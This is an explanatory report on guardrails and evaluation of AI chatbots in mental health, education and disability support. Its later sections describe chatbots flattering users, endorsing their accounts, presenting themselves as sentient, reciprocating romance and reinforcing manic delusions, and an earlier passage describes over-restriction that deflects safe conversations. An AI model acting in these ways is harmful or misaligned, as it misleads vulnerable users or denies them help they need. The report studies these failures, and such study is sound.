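# Constraining AI Language Models in Mental Health, Education and Disability Support

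## What makes a domain socially sensitive and how a model can be constrained

A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data and then adapts, or lets others adapt, to many uses. The best known are language models, which write a reply by predicting one fragment of text after another. Some also read images. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT runs on a language model. Developers built these systems as general tools, but people soon began using them for emotional support, schoolwork and help with disabilities, and schools, clinics and companies now build products for the same purposes.

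Mental health, education and disability support are socially sensitive domains, meaning that success has no agreed measure and harm occurs through a person's emotions, learning or dependence on help. For mental health, *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) gives the example of a system in a clinic waiting room that offers generic calming techniques to a patient, who finds the advice dismissive and becomes more anxious. In education, even a correct answer can do harm if it replaces the student's own work. *When AI Does the Homework, Students Lose the Skills That Matter Most* (Schwartz, 2026) relays a researcher's account of touring 32 American classrooms, where students typed schoolwork questions into Google and pasted in the AI summary, usually without reading it. In disability support, a teacher might ask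 a chatbot to help draft an individualized education program (IEP), the document that sets out a disabled pupil's goals and services in American schools. Education Week (2025) reported that AI tools sometimes invent studies or misstate their findings, and the literature behind the models reflects disabled people's lives poorly. The resulting plan may contain these flaws and still look professional.

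### Why errors are hard to see

A reply to someone who has just described a panic attack can't be checked against a right answer the way a sum can. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians who rated replies for the company agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. Some of this disagreement is about values. A parent, a teacher and a fifteen-year-old may want different things from the same tutor, and none of them is simply mistaken.

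The harm also depends on how the person reacts. "Have you thought about talking to a doctor?" is sensible advice for a user who has a doctor, but a user whom two clinics have turned away may hear it as a third refusal. A tester who scores only the text of the reply can therefore miss this harm.

Harm can also take time to show. Schwartz, who studies students' use of AI at the research organisation RAND, cites a working paper in which David Strömberg, Victor Lei and Yanhui Wu followed more than 26,000 Chinese students in grades 7 to 12 over 30 months. The economists compared students who took up generative AI at different times. They estimate that AI use cut the time spent on homework, raised homework grades, and lowered closed-book exam scores by about 20% against earlier averages. The exact size deserves some caution, because students reported their own start dates and the estimate assumes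 that nothing else, such as motivation, changed for a student at about the same time. But the pattern explains why nobody would catch the problem early, since students, parents and teachers all see rising grades until the exam.

Users often have difficulty checking a model's answers, because people tend to ask for help with things they cannot do or judge alone. A student who could spot the flaw in an explanation would have little need for it. A blind person who asks what a photograph shows cannot check the description by looking. Someone in a manic episode may feel most understood by a reply that reinforces the episode, so user satisfaction is a poor measure of safety.

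### The kinds of guardrail

A guardrail is anything that restricts what a deployed model says or does. Most products layer several guardrails, which differ considerably in what they can enforce.

Training is the earliest layer of constraint. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare replies, and the developer adjusts the model towards the kind they prefer. In a variant called Constitutional AI, the model criticises and revises its own replies against a written list of principles, and the developer trains it on the results. Training affects every reply and needs no extra component when the model is in use. It makes the intended behaviour more likely but does not guarantee it, and the training examples cover only a tiny part of what users will type. Too much training of this kind leads to over-restriction, which means blocking or deflecting a conversation that would have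 been safe and useful. *The Opportunities and Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health* (Lawrence, Schneider and colleagues, 2024) describes an early case. Physicians rated answers to questions about postpartum depression, and ChatGPT averaged 3.93 out of 4 for clinical accuracy. Google's Bard scored lower, partly because it had a policy of telling people who asked about mental health to consult a professional.

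A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a developer gives the model before the user's first message, such as to act as a patient tutor, withhold the final answer, or recommend a crisis line if the user mentions self-harm. A school or clinic can write one in an afternoon. The model usually follows the instructions but is not guaranteed to, and small changes in wording can change its behaviour. It can also follow them less reliably as a conversation goes on. Ramnauth and colleagues describe a tutor that begins by explaining step by step and later becomes repetitive or far too advanced, and a support agent that applies its self-harm rule to an explicit statement about self-harm but misses signs that build up over several turns.

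A guard model is a separate classifier that reads messages or replies and flags or blocks some of them. Meta's Llama Guard and OpenAI's Moderation API, for instance, sort text into fixed categories such as self-harm, hate speech and sexual content. Ordinary software enforces the block, so a blocked reply is never sent, but this works only if the classifier flags the text. Those categories don't cover a tutor that does a pupil's homework. The operator also has to choose a threshold, and a more sensitive setting catches more dangerous messages but also flags more harmless ones. When dangerous messages are rare, false alarms can outnumber real cases even with an accurate classifier, a problem OpenAI compares to screening for a rare disease.

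A runtime observer checks each proposed reply against rules and the conversation so far before the system releases it. It can let the reply through, require a new one, or redirect the conversation. Ramnauth and colleagues, who treat guardrails as control over whole conversations, favour this design. An observer can enforce a rule only as far as someone has written it in a form that a program can check. "Do not name a medication" is fairly easy to check, but developers must translate "Be empathetic" into signs that a program can detect, and that program is often another language model that makes its own errors. Extra checks also add delay. Developers can guarantee the form of an output, such as a correctly structured list, but problems in conversations about grief seldom concern form.

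In human review, a person checks what the model produces before it has consequences, as when a teacher reads a drafted plan before the family sees it. A hand-off passes the user from the model to a person or a crisis service. ChatGPT had versions of both by September 2025, according to THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025): it referred users to suicide prevention lines such as 988 in the United States and Samaritans in the United Kingdom, and people reviewed cases of possible harm to others. A person can consider circumstances that are missing from a classifier's input, and can act outside the chat. But reviewers see only what is sent to them, and busy reviewers may approve whatever looks finished. Showing a phone number is also a weak hand-off, because the user still has to make the call.

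The last kind of guardrail limits who may use a system at all, through age limits, school bans or access only under a clinician's supervision. Where such a limit holds, it reduces exposure to zero, which no other guardrail does, but it is hard to enforce. Schwartz advised a subcommittee of the Los Angeles school board that pupils up to grade 12 should have no access to general-purpose chatbots or to the AI summaries above Google's search results. Google says it cannot keep those summaries from appearing, so the district would be banning something it cannot turn off. An age limit also requires a way to know a user's age. Limiting access does not improve the replies that permitted users get, and it denies the system's benefits to everyone else.

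### Average quality and reliability

Suppose that 99% of a chatbot's replies are acceptable. That is a statement about average quality. Reliability concerns something else, the chance that a whole conversation stays acceptable from start to finish. If errors are independent, so that a bad reply is equally likely at every point whatever came before, the chances multiply. For a conversation of 50 replies:

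0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605

So about 60% of such conversations contain no bad replies. Over 200 replies, which someone who chats every evening will soon reach, the chance of seeing none drops to about 13%. To keep 99% of 50-reply conversations free of bad replies, a developer would have to limit them to about one in 5,000.

The meaning of a published reliability percentage depends on whether it counts conversations or single replies. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that its latest models kept "over 95% reliability" in a set of difficult long conversations, but its announcement did not specify the unit. At 95%, about one in twenty conversations goes wrong if the unit is the conversation. If the unit is the single reply and errors are independent, only about 8% of 50-reply conversations have no errors.

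Errors tend to cluster within conversations, so it is unrealistic to treat them as independent. Each reply becomes part of the text from which the model produces the next one, so a misjudgement in the tenth reply tends to carry over into the eleventh. The user also stays the same, and if something about their way of writing misled the model once, it will probably do so again. If a chatbot gives perfect replies in 99 conversations out of 100 and bad replies throughout the other, its average quality is still 99%, but the share of conversations without errors is 99% rather than the 60% expected if errors were independent. That looks like a great improvement, but one person has received 50 bad replies in a row, and may well be the person whose state of mind was hardest to read.

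The error rate can also rise as a conversation gets longer. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* lists long conversations among the areas where the company's safeguards needed strengthening. One reason is drift, in which a conversation gradually moves away from acceptable behaviour, though each reply may look acceptable alone. For example, a user complains about a sister, and the model sympathises. Forty replies later, they are planning how to cut off the user's whole family, and no single step was large enough to trigger a filter. Signs of danger in a user's messages are also hard to detect when they are scattered across the conversation. In May 2026, OpenAI still described risk that becomes clear only over time as a long-term challenge.

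Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this is inaccurate or against the user's interests, often causes drift. Training is a plausible cause of sycophancy, since people who rate replies may well favour the ones that take their side. In a single exchange, sycophancy is mostly an irritation, as when a model praises a weak essay. Over a long conversation, it creates a feedback loop in which the user takes the model's agreement as confirmation and states the belief more strongly, and the model then agrees with the stronger version.

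### How many people use AI in these domains

Estimates of how many adults use chatbots for emotional support vary widely. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026), which surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026, found that one in ten used chatbots for emotional support and a smaller share for companionship. Among adults under 30, the share using them for emotional support was one in five, according to Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support from chatbots*. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) found that 27% of adults who go online make significant emotional or social use of chatbots. Growth in use between the February and September surveys may explain part of the gap. More of it probably comes from Elon's broader question, since "emotional or social" use covers much more than support, and from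 its exclusion of adults who do not use the internet.

The numbers are higher among younger people. Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reported in November that 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Those who used it as a friend also reported more loneliness. Gallup's researchers could not tell whether lonely people seek out AI, whether AI changes their social lives, or whether something else explains both. About 93% of respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most of those who used AI as a companion had friends.

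In October 2025, OpenAI estimated from its own traffic that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. THE Journal had reported more than 700 million weekly users the month before, so that share is roughly a million people a week. OpenAI gave the same share, 0.15%, for possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, and 0.07% for possible signs of psychosis or mania, with some overlap between the groups. These estimates are over a year old, and the company warned that they might change materially as its methods improved. They are also sensitive to small detection errors, since a detector that wrongly flagged one harmless user in a thousand would produce a rate of 0.1% by itself. Subtracting that many false flags from the 0.15% would still leave about a third of a million people a week, which is a very large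 number for one product.

Students commonly use AI for schoolwork. Pew surveyed 1,458 American teenagers in autumn 2025 and found that 54% used AI for help with schoolwork (Angelo, *More than half of teens are using AI for schoolwork*, 2026). RAND surveyed 1,214 students, from middle school to college, and found that 62% used it for homework in December 2025, up from 48% in May (MeriTalk SLG, *AI Use for Homework Jumps, Schools Urged to Clarify Rules*). In the same survey, 67% said that more AI use for schoolwork harms critical thinking. Many students seem to suspect that AI use is harmful in general but continue anyway, perhaps because no single night's homework seems important enough to matter. Use among American teenagers was still rising fast in 2026, and Diliberti (2026), in *Higher-Income Parents Use AI More*, found that richer parents encourage it more. The Digital Wellness Lab's *Recommendations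 for Industry* reports that learning was the main use of chatbots among the nearly 3,000 teenagers it surveyed in the United States, Brazil and France.

Data on AI use are scarcest in disability support. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American nonprofit, surveyed 275 special education teachers about the 2024–25 school year, and 57% said they had used AI for individualized education programs (IEPs) or for plans to accommodate pupils' disabilities, up from 39% the year before. Michigan Public (2026) still cited that figure in May 2026, along with university research in which AI, used appropriately, helped teachers write the plans. The survey covers only teachers, so it doesn't measure how many disabled people use AI themselves, for example to read a letter or fill in a form, which is the number most needed to compare risk.

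### Five criteria for comparing risk

The first consideration is how many people are exposed, and the count should cover people in the relevant situation. A third of young people use an AI companion, and 0.15% of ChatGPT's users show signs of suicidal planning. Both groups are large, but only the second is defined by signs of suicide risk.

The likelihood of error is best measured per conversation, for the reasons above, and on the people who use the product. Results from deliberately hard tests do not carry over directly to ordinary use. OpenAI picks test conversations that are likely to produce bad replies, and says the error rates do not represent normal traffic. Such a test is useful for comparing two models, but it gives a poor estimate of how many users come to harm.

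Severity is how bad the outcome is when an error causes harm, from a wasted evening to a death. Reversibility, which is separate from severity, is how far the harm can be undone. A student who has skipped a term of algebra can still learn it, with extra time and some embarrassment, but a pupil who spends a year under an unsuitable support plan cannot get that year back.

The fifth criterion is whether the user can notice the error, which determines how often the other four matter. Users can discard a reply they recognize as wrong, but if they can't tell, they will act on it and keep using the model, so a modest error can accumulate over months.

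Multiplying exposure by likelihood gives an expected number of errors, but severity has to stay a separate judgement because nobody has a common unit for a lost exam grade and a worsened depression. The scores also apply to particular uses more than to whole domains. In 2024, Lawrence and colleagues graded the risks of language models in mental health and rated the danger of practising beyond one's competence as lower for explaining a condition than for assessing or treating it. An app that explains panic disorder and an app that treats it would need separate assessments, even if both ran on the same model.

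## How clinicians and automated judges score crisis conversations

To estimate how often a chatbot mishandles a crisis, most researchers write a rubric, a list of criteria for scoring a reply or a whole conversation. Clinicians are well suited to apply it, but their time is expensive and developers release new models every few months. Many researchers therefore use an automated judge, a language model that applies the rubric in place of a human rater. They usually replace the patient as well, with a simulated user, a language model that plays a person in distress. This spares people in crisis from serving as test subjects and lets researchers test every chatbot with the same simulated patient. Because language models then produce both the conversation and the scores, the scores are only as good as the researchers' checks of the simulated user and the judge against real people.

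### The K-Bench procedure

*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) used this approach on a large scale. It tested 125 configurations of 33 language models. Each configuration combined a model with a system prompt and a setting for how long the model reasons before it answers. A panel of ten, including clinicians, former patients, researchers and AI developers, met about every two weeks to decide what the test should measure. The panel wanted to test both whether a chatbot spots a crisis and whether it can hold a safe and useful conversation while it finds out how serious the risk is.

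The simulated patients are based on accounts from people with experience of suicide, self-harm, domestic violence or substance misuse. The researchers expanded these accounts using 122 variables, such as past trauma, sources of support and how openly the person talks, which produced 14,400 possible cases. The test uses a fixed set of 200. In 160 of them the patient faces at least one of these four risks, and the other 40 carry no risk. The set is far more severe than ordinary chatbot conversations. In 89 cases the danger is imminent, which the rubric defines by signs such as clear intent, a plan or access to means.

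OpenAI's GPT-4o plays every patient. Its instructions make the risk emerge gradually over up to 20 turns, so a chatbot that considers only the opening message can miss it. To see whether these patients sound real, Vowels and colleagues compared their wording with 50 voice conversations between real users and Amanda, a mental health chatbot, and found substantial overlap. But the studies that supplied the real conversations had not let people at risk continue, so the comparison covers only patients without risk and doesn't show whether the simulated suicidal patients talk like real ones.

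The rubric has 47 components in seven dimensions. Clinical judgement covers whether the chatbot recognises the risk and interprets it correctly. Risk exploration covers what the chatbot then finds out, such as how immediate the danger is, what has happened before and what might protect the person. The other five dimensions cover ethics, supportiveness, psychological knowledge, cultural competence, and respect for the user's autonomy and the limits of the chatbot's role. Raters answer most questions with yes, partly, no or not applicable.

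Six clinicians, some still in training, applied the rubric to 151 transcripts, with at least three clinicians rating each transcript. Each clinician had first marked five practice transcripts and reviewed the results with the researchers. The most common answer to each question became the consensus, and two researchers settled ties and discrepancies. GPT-4o also served as the automated judge, using instructions the team tuned and then froze. Its answers matched the consensus on 94.2% of 6,751 comparisons, while the clinicians matched one another on 89.4% of theirs.

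### High marks for recognising risk, lower marks for exploring it

The frozen judge then scored every configuration on all 200 patients. The table shows the models' scores, out of 100, next to the agreement figures for the same parts of the rubric.

| Part of the rubric | Clinicians matching one another | Judge matching the consensus | Average model score | Lowest to highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
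| Clinical judgement | 98.2% | 100.0% | 99.8 | 77.0–100.0 |
| Risk exploration | 82.1% | 87.0% | 79.9 | 22.1–93.1 |
| Other five dimensions | 92.3% | 99.0% | 98.3–99.8 | 75.1–100.0 |
| Severity of the patient's risk | 75.3% | 82.5% | – | – |

The models score close to the maximum on clinical judgement, with little difference between them, but their scores on risk exploration vary widely. A chatbot can notice that a user is suicidal, respond warmly and recommend a crisis line, yet never ask whether the user has a plan or is alone. Nix (2026) described a related gap in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*. New research in October found that chatbots were good at spotting distress but often poor at referring users to resources.

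The overall score hides much of this variation because many of its parts are near 100. Overall scores ranged from 81.2, for a configuration of a small IBM model, to 99.0, for GPT-5.5. On a combined-risk score, which counts only clinical judgement and risk exploration, the same IBM configuration fell to 52.4, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 96.1. One configuration of Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite ranked 91st overall but 41st on risk. A clinic that chose by overall score could therefore reject a model that handles risk better than the one it picks.

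Even the risk scores are somewhat generous. Some conversations reached the turn limit before the chatbot got to safety planning or referral. Raters marked those items as not applicable, so the model lost no points. A real user who closed the app at that moment would have no safety plan.

K-Bench also tested system prompts as a guardrail by running many models with both a minimal prompt, which called the model a helpful assistant, and a therapeutic one. The therapeutic prompt raised the combined-risk score in 24 matched pairs and lowered it in 37, for an average gain of 0.11 points. The weak IBM model gained almost 18 points and one setting of Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 6, but one setting of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super lost 6. The therapeutic prompt may not have helped more because it asked for warm, short, user-led replies and did not tell the model to screen for risk, while the rubric rewards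 asking about risk. Longer reasoning didn't help on average either, and lowered the score in 21 of 30 pairs. Developers can't assume that adding a caring prompt makes a good model safer, and have to test that exact combination.

Vowels and colleagues tested models through the interfaces that developers use to build products, but most people use an app, which may add filters, memory or crisis banners. Transluce, an independent evaluator of AI systems, examined that difference in an August 2026 study of over 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated users and 77 model variants. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave it special access. Apart from the crisis banners, the consumer apps were not generally safer than the developer versions. K-Bench's scores therefore probably do not understate the apps' safety by much, at least for those three companies.

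The study has commercial ties. Kivira Health, a British company, paid to have the platform built, and its chief technology officer, Matthew Vowels, led the study with his wife, Laura Vowels. A software engineer on the project had been a consultant for Kivira, and after his work on K-Bench ended he joined OpenAI, whose models lead the overall ranking. These ties don't show that the scores are biased, but outsiders can't fully check the scores and have to trust the people who run the test, because the patients, transcripts, individual ratings and code are all private. Vowels and colleagues keep them private so that developers can't train models on the test, which would raise scores without making the models safer with unfamiliar patients.

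### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

K-Bench's consensus depends on clinicians broadly agreeing on what makes a good reply. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* and found little support for it. The researchers, most at Stanford University and one at Microsoft, wrote prompts from imaginary users, varying how severe the users' problems were and how directly they described them. Four models, GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2, each answered 90 prompts. Three certified psychiatrists then rated all 360 replies from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including correctness, empathy, and the severity and likelihood of harm. The psychiatrists had taken part in a 90-minute calibration session, used the same written descriptions of each score, and did not know which model had produced which reply.

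The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). It estimates how much of the variation in the ratings comes from differences between the replies, as opposed to differences between the raters and leftover noise:

ICC = V(replies) / [V(replies) + V(raters) + V(noise)]

V stands for variance, a measure of spread. The ICC is 1 if all raters give each reply the same mark and the marks differ between replies, and 0 if the marks depend only on who is rating. In the version that Jafari and colleagues used, a consistently stricter rater lowers the ICC even if everyone ranks the replies in the same order. An ICC under 0.40 is commonly considered poor. The ICCs for the eight factors ranged from 0.087, for how clearly a reply sets out the limits of an AI, to 0.295, for active listening. Pooled over all factors, the ICC was 0.269, so only about 27% of the variation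 in marks reflected differences between replies.

Psychiatrists disagreed most about the highest-stakes replies, those that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, and least about replies on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The average deviation for suicide and ADHD replies differed by only 0.14 points on a five-point scale, a statistically significant but modest gap.

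Jafari and colleagues interviewed the three psychiatrists and attribute their disagreement to differences in clinical philosophy. The most lenient psychiatrist asked first whether a reply could hurt someone and was fairly content if it could not. The second worried about replies "so cold or generic that the person closes the chat" and never tries again. The strictest put most weight on the user's culture and circumstances, which a chatbot can't know. In the ratings for an AI's limits, the strictest psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 and reserved high marks for replies that explicitly told the user they came from an AI and not a professional. The most lenient was satisfied if a reply did not pose as therapy and suggested professional help. Of the 170 replies that the most lenient psychiatrist rated 4, the strictest gave 163 a 2.

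The psychiatrists' disagreement looks much more like the result of different rules than of carelessness. Better measurement could still help. A rubric could have separate items for whether the reply states that it comes from an AI and whether it recommends professional help, and the two psychiatrists would probably agree on both. They would still disagree about which of the two a chatbot's reply must include, so somebody would have to decide openly what to require.

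Averaging does not settle that choice either. With n raters, the reliability of their average mark is:

n × ICC / [1 + (n − 1) × ICC]

For three psychiatrists and an ICC of 0.269, this gives a reliability of 0.525. Reaching 0.75, which the same convention calls excellent, would take about nine psychiatrists, or 32 for the factor on an AI's limits. Another panel of similar psychiatrists would then arrive at nearly the same average. But if one psychiatrist rates a reply 2 and another rates it 4, the average is 3, which neither of them thinks is right. Developers who train a model on averaged ratings would train it towards a standard that none of the experts holds.

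The low ICC may not come entirely from the raters' differing philosophies. The paper describes 5 as the best mark on every factor, yet it treats the strictest psychiatrist's averages of 4.73 and 4.78 on the two harm scales as a sign that this rater saw more danger than the others. If 5 meant safest, which seems likelier because the replies came from four mainstream models, the psychiatrist found them nearly harmless. The marks then had little room to vary, and a small V(replies) produces a low ICC even when raters' marks are close together.

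### How much agreement is due to chance

K-Bench reports exact agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. This measure is easy to understand, but it can be high even when the raters' judgments are almost unrelated. Suppose two clinicians each independently fail 5% of items at random and pass the rest. They will both pass an item 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the time and both fail it 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time, so they will agree on 90.5% of items by chance.

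Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It measures how far two raters get from chance agreement towards perfect agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two clinicians in the example agree on 92% of items, kappa is (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16. In a set of 100 items, each clinician would have failed five, with only one in common. They therefore agree very poorly on which replies are dangerous, although 92% sounds excellent.

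When passes and failures are about equally common, correcting for chance agreement lowers the score less. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues compared an automated judge with the majority view of experts on a broad range of chatbot behaviour. The two agreed in 83.3% of cases, well below the 92% in the example, but kappa was 0.667, which implies that chance agreement was only 50%.

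The same reasoning applies to K-Bench. Clinicians agreed 92.3% of the time across the five dimensions outside risk, but the tested models average at least 98 out of 100 on each of these. If the 151 transcripts that the clinicians rated were similarly good, a rater who answered yes to everything would have done about as well. The 82.1% agreement on risk exploration is more informative because models often fail there. If the items were yes-or-no questions and 80% of answers were yes, chance agreement would be 68% and kappa about 0.44. This estimate is rough because the real scale includes "partly" and the true share of yes answers may differ. A kappa of 0.44 is still better than the psychiatrists' ICCs, which run on a similar scale from chance to perfect agreement, but the gap is much smaller than comparing 82% with 0.27 suggests.

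The tasks also differ, and agreement seems to fall when raters judge how well a chatbot did rather than what it did. K-Bench's clinicians mostly judged whether something had happened in a conversation, such as whether the chatbot asked about earlier episodes. The psychiatrists graded the quality of a single reply on a five-point scale. In *Are Large Language Models Clinically Safe in Mental Health Crises?*, from Sentio, an American organisation that trains therapists, raters looked for five concrete behaviours, such as naming the risk and giving a specific resource. Their Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.775. OpenAI's clinicians judged the broader question of whether a reply was desirable, and agreed 71–77% of the time. That corresponds to a kappa of 0.42 to 0.54 if half of the replies were desirable, and to a lower kappa if most were.

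K-Bench's data show the same pattern. Clinicians also rated the patient's risk as none, low, high or imminent, and for suicide they gave the same rating only 65.7% of the time. Most disagreements on severity were between neighbouring levels, especially high and imminent, and the choice between those two can decide whether someone calls an ambulance. The two studies therefore conflict less than their headline numbers do. Clinicians can agree fairly well on whether a chatbot asked the right questions, but they agree much less on how urgent the danger is or how good the answer was.

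### What a well-calibrated judge can do

Calibration here means comparing an automated judge's answers with those of clinicians and adjusting the judge until they match closely. Vowels and colleagues conclude that their judge applied the rubric more consistently than individual clinicians, since it matched the clinicians' consensus 94.2% of the time and the clinicians matched each other only 89.4% of the time. But the two figures aren't directly comparable, because a consensus smooths out individual slips and is therefore easier to match than another individual.

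Suppose a typical clinician also matched the consensus on 94.2% of yes-or-no items, and that clinicians made their errors independently. Two of them would then agree whenever both were right or both were wrong:

0.942² + 0.058² ≈ 0.891

That is almost exactly the 89.4% that the clinicians achieved. On these figures, the judge is about as close to the consensus as one ordinary clinician would be, which is useful because it can mark thousands of conversations overnight. It may be a little worse than that, because the 94.2% covers all 151 transcripts, probably including some that the team used to tune the judge's instructions.

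Agreement with clinicians also doesn't rule out bias towards particular models. GPT-4o both plays the patients and marks the conversations, and it comes from the company whose models lead the overall ranking. A judge might favour replies written in a style like its own. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) guards against this by using judges from three different developers. It compares 20 models on 610 mental health conversations from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. These judges also found little difference between the leading models, which were statistically tied.

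Vowels and colleagues describe two further tests that use simulated patients and automated judges. VERA-MH consists of 90 conversations of 20 turns with models from three developers, and covers only suicide risk. As in K-Bench, its judge matched the clinicians' consensus more often than the clinicians matched one another. SIM-VAIL tested nine chatbots with 30 profiles of difficult users, and its automated scores aligned closely with clinical ratings. Its conversations stop after ten turns, or sooner if the chatbot fails, so they are shorter than those in tests built on real delusional conversations. Both tests are open, so other researchers can repeat them and developers can train on them.

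OpenAI has also openly released a broader test. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), published in September, argues that most evaluations concentrate on emergencies and apply broad criteria fixed in advance. More than 80 licensed mental health experts helped build the benchmark, which also covers everyday stress, difficult relationships and supporting someone else in trouble. DoNews' *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026), an automatically generated brief on a Chinese technology news site, reports that the benchmark has 1,215 synthetic conversations in 19 languages and 5,262 weighted criteria, and that the experts came from 22 countries. The simulated users include teenagers, adults and carers.

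The wider range is an improvement, because most people who talk to a chatbot about their feelings are not in an emergency, and a model that treats every bad day as one will drive them away. The scoring weights deserve as much attention as the conversations, because anyone who decides how many points a reply earns for stating that it comes from an AI takes a side between the strictest and the most lenient of the three psychiatrists. The test's organiser also makes ChatGPT, but the benchmark is open, so critics can at least examine its criteria.

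### What users prefer and what experts look for

A simpler way to judge emotional support is to ask people which replies they like, as developers do on a huge scale when they train models on human preferences. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary raters tend to overlook one behaviour that clinicians would want to know about.

The researchers took 2,991 Reddit posts in which people were venting or asking for advice. GPT-5.6 Luna answered each post three times, once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. Two automated judges from other developers then checked the answers for soothing (comforting the person), reframing (offering another way of seeing the situation) and endorsing (agreeing with the person's own account of who or what is to blame). If someone writes that a colleague is trying to ruin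 them, "that sounds exhausting" soothes, while "yes, they clearly want you gone" endorses.

Asking the model to act as a friend or a therapist made its replies more soothing than the default. But as a friend it endorsed more and reframed less, and as a therapist it did the opposite. The model also endorsed more when users vented than when they asked for advice, even after the researchers adjusted for topic and for how negative the post was. Endorsement may be harmless when the user is right about a colleague, but the model has only the user's account. A product designer who writes "be a supportive friend" into a system prompt may therefore increase sycophancy without intending to.

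The automated judges agreed substantially with clinically trained raters on these behaviours, but untrained raters did not. By majority vote, the untrained raters detected only 60% of the endorsements that both clinically trained raters had identified, though they correctly cleared 86% of the replies without any. If 30 of 100 replies endorsed the user's view, the untrained panel would catch 18, miss 12 and wrongly flag about 10 others. Its total of about 28 would be so close to the true 30 that a developer could easily think the panel was accurate.

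The untrained raters also found the friend, the therapist and the default about equally helpful and desirable. A developer who relied on their preferences would have no reason to choose the therapist's style over the friend's, even though the model told people different things in each. Users' ratings are a poor check on whether a reply has subtly confirmed something untrue, though asking users is still the best way to learn whether it feels cold or condescending, which clinicians may misjudge.

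A reply that clinicians approve of may not help the person who receives it. Chi and colleagues analysed only the first reply to each post and did not follow the people who wrote the posts, so their data do not prove that endorsement makes distress worse, though the idea is plausible. K-Bench has a similar limit because it measures how well a conversation fits its rubric. A chatbot could ask every question about risk in the right order and still leave a frightened person feeling interrogated, but the simulated patient would keep answering. Trials that measure patients' outcomes are needed to find out whether real people seek help sooner, feel less depressed or survive more often.

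## Chatbots that reinforce delusions over long conversations

A delusion is a false belief that a person keeps regardless of the evidence against it. Since 2025, doctors and journalists have described people whose delusions grew during weeks of intensive chatbot use. The press calls this "AI psychosis", but most reported cases lack the hallucinations and disordered thinking of a full psychotic illness.

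*First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties who started using ChatGPT heavily for his master's thesis and moved on to personal questions. Within eight weeks he had a severe manic episode. He believed that he belonged to an international resistance movement and could protect Europe from American tariffs by predicting the stock market. ChatGPT consistently supported these beliefs, and he contacted several politicians about them. Neither he nor his family had any history of mental illness. He entered a psychiatric ward, and seven months after leaving it he had a full-time job and no symptoms.

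*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined what chatbots write in such cases, using 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm, many of whom came from a support group. About half of the logs contained pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and about half discussed whether the AI was sentient. Some users believed they had supernatural powers or that someone was watching them. All 19 expressed romantic or friendly attachment to the chatbot. One user, who believed that OpenAI was committing genocide, died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

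More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. In 37.5%, the chatbot gave the user or their ideas grand significance, and in 21.2% it presented itself as sentient. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within three messages. Conversations lasted more than twice as long after romantic messages as after others. Romantic messages may prolong conversations, or people who are already attached may talk longer.

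The themes of these delusions are old. In Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*, the researcher Hamilton Morrin compares them to earlier delusions that radios were listening to people or satellites were spying on them. But unlike a chatbot, a radio could not reply to a listener who believed it was sending them personal messages.

### Association and causation

In these cases, delusions and chatbot use grew together, but that doesn't prove that one caused the other. Mania brings sleeplessness and an urge to talk, so heavy chatbot use can be an early symptom. Mania also often first appears in early adulthood, so Østergaard's patient might have fallen ill anyway. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man whose chatbot appeared to support his delusions and contradict medical advice, but drugs had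 triggered his episode. Østergaard concludes that chatbots can lead to severe delusions. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, concludes more cautiously that the evidence suggests possible mechanisms but can't establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

Hospital records give a better idea of who is affected. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports on a study of 215,712 mental health patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Zachary Bergson and colleagues classified 28 of them, or 0.013%, as having psychosis linked to chatbot use. Of these, 61% were in their first episode of psychosis, compared with 29% of another 28 patients who had delusions about AI but no recorded use of it. The chatbot had worsened existing symptoms in 64% of the linked cases and rarely set off new ones. The true number of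 cases is probably higher, because the study counted only patients whose chatbot use had been recorded.

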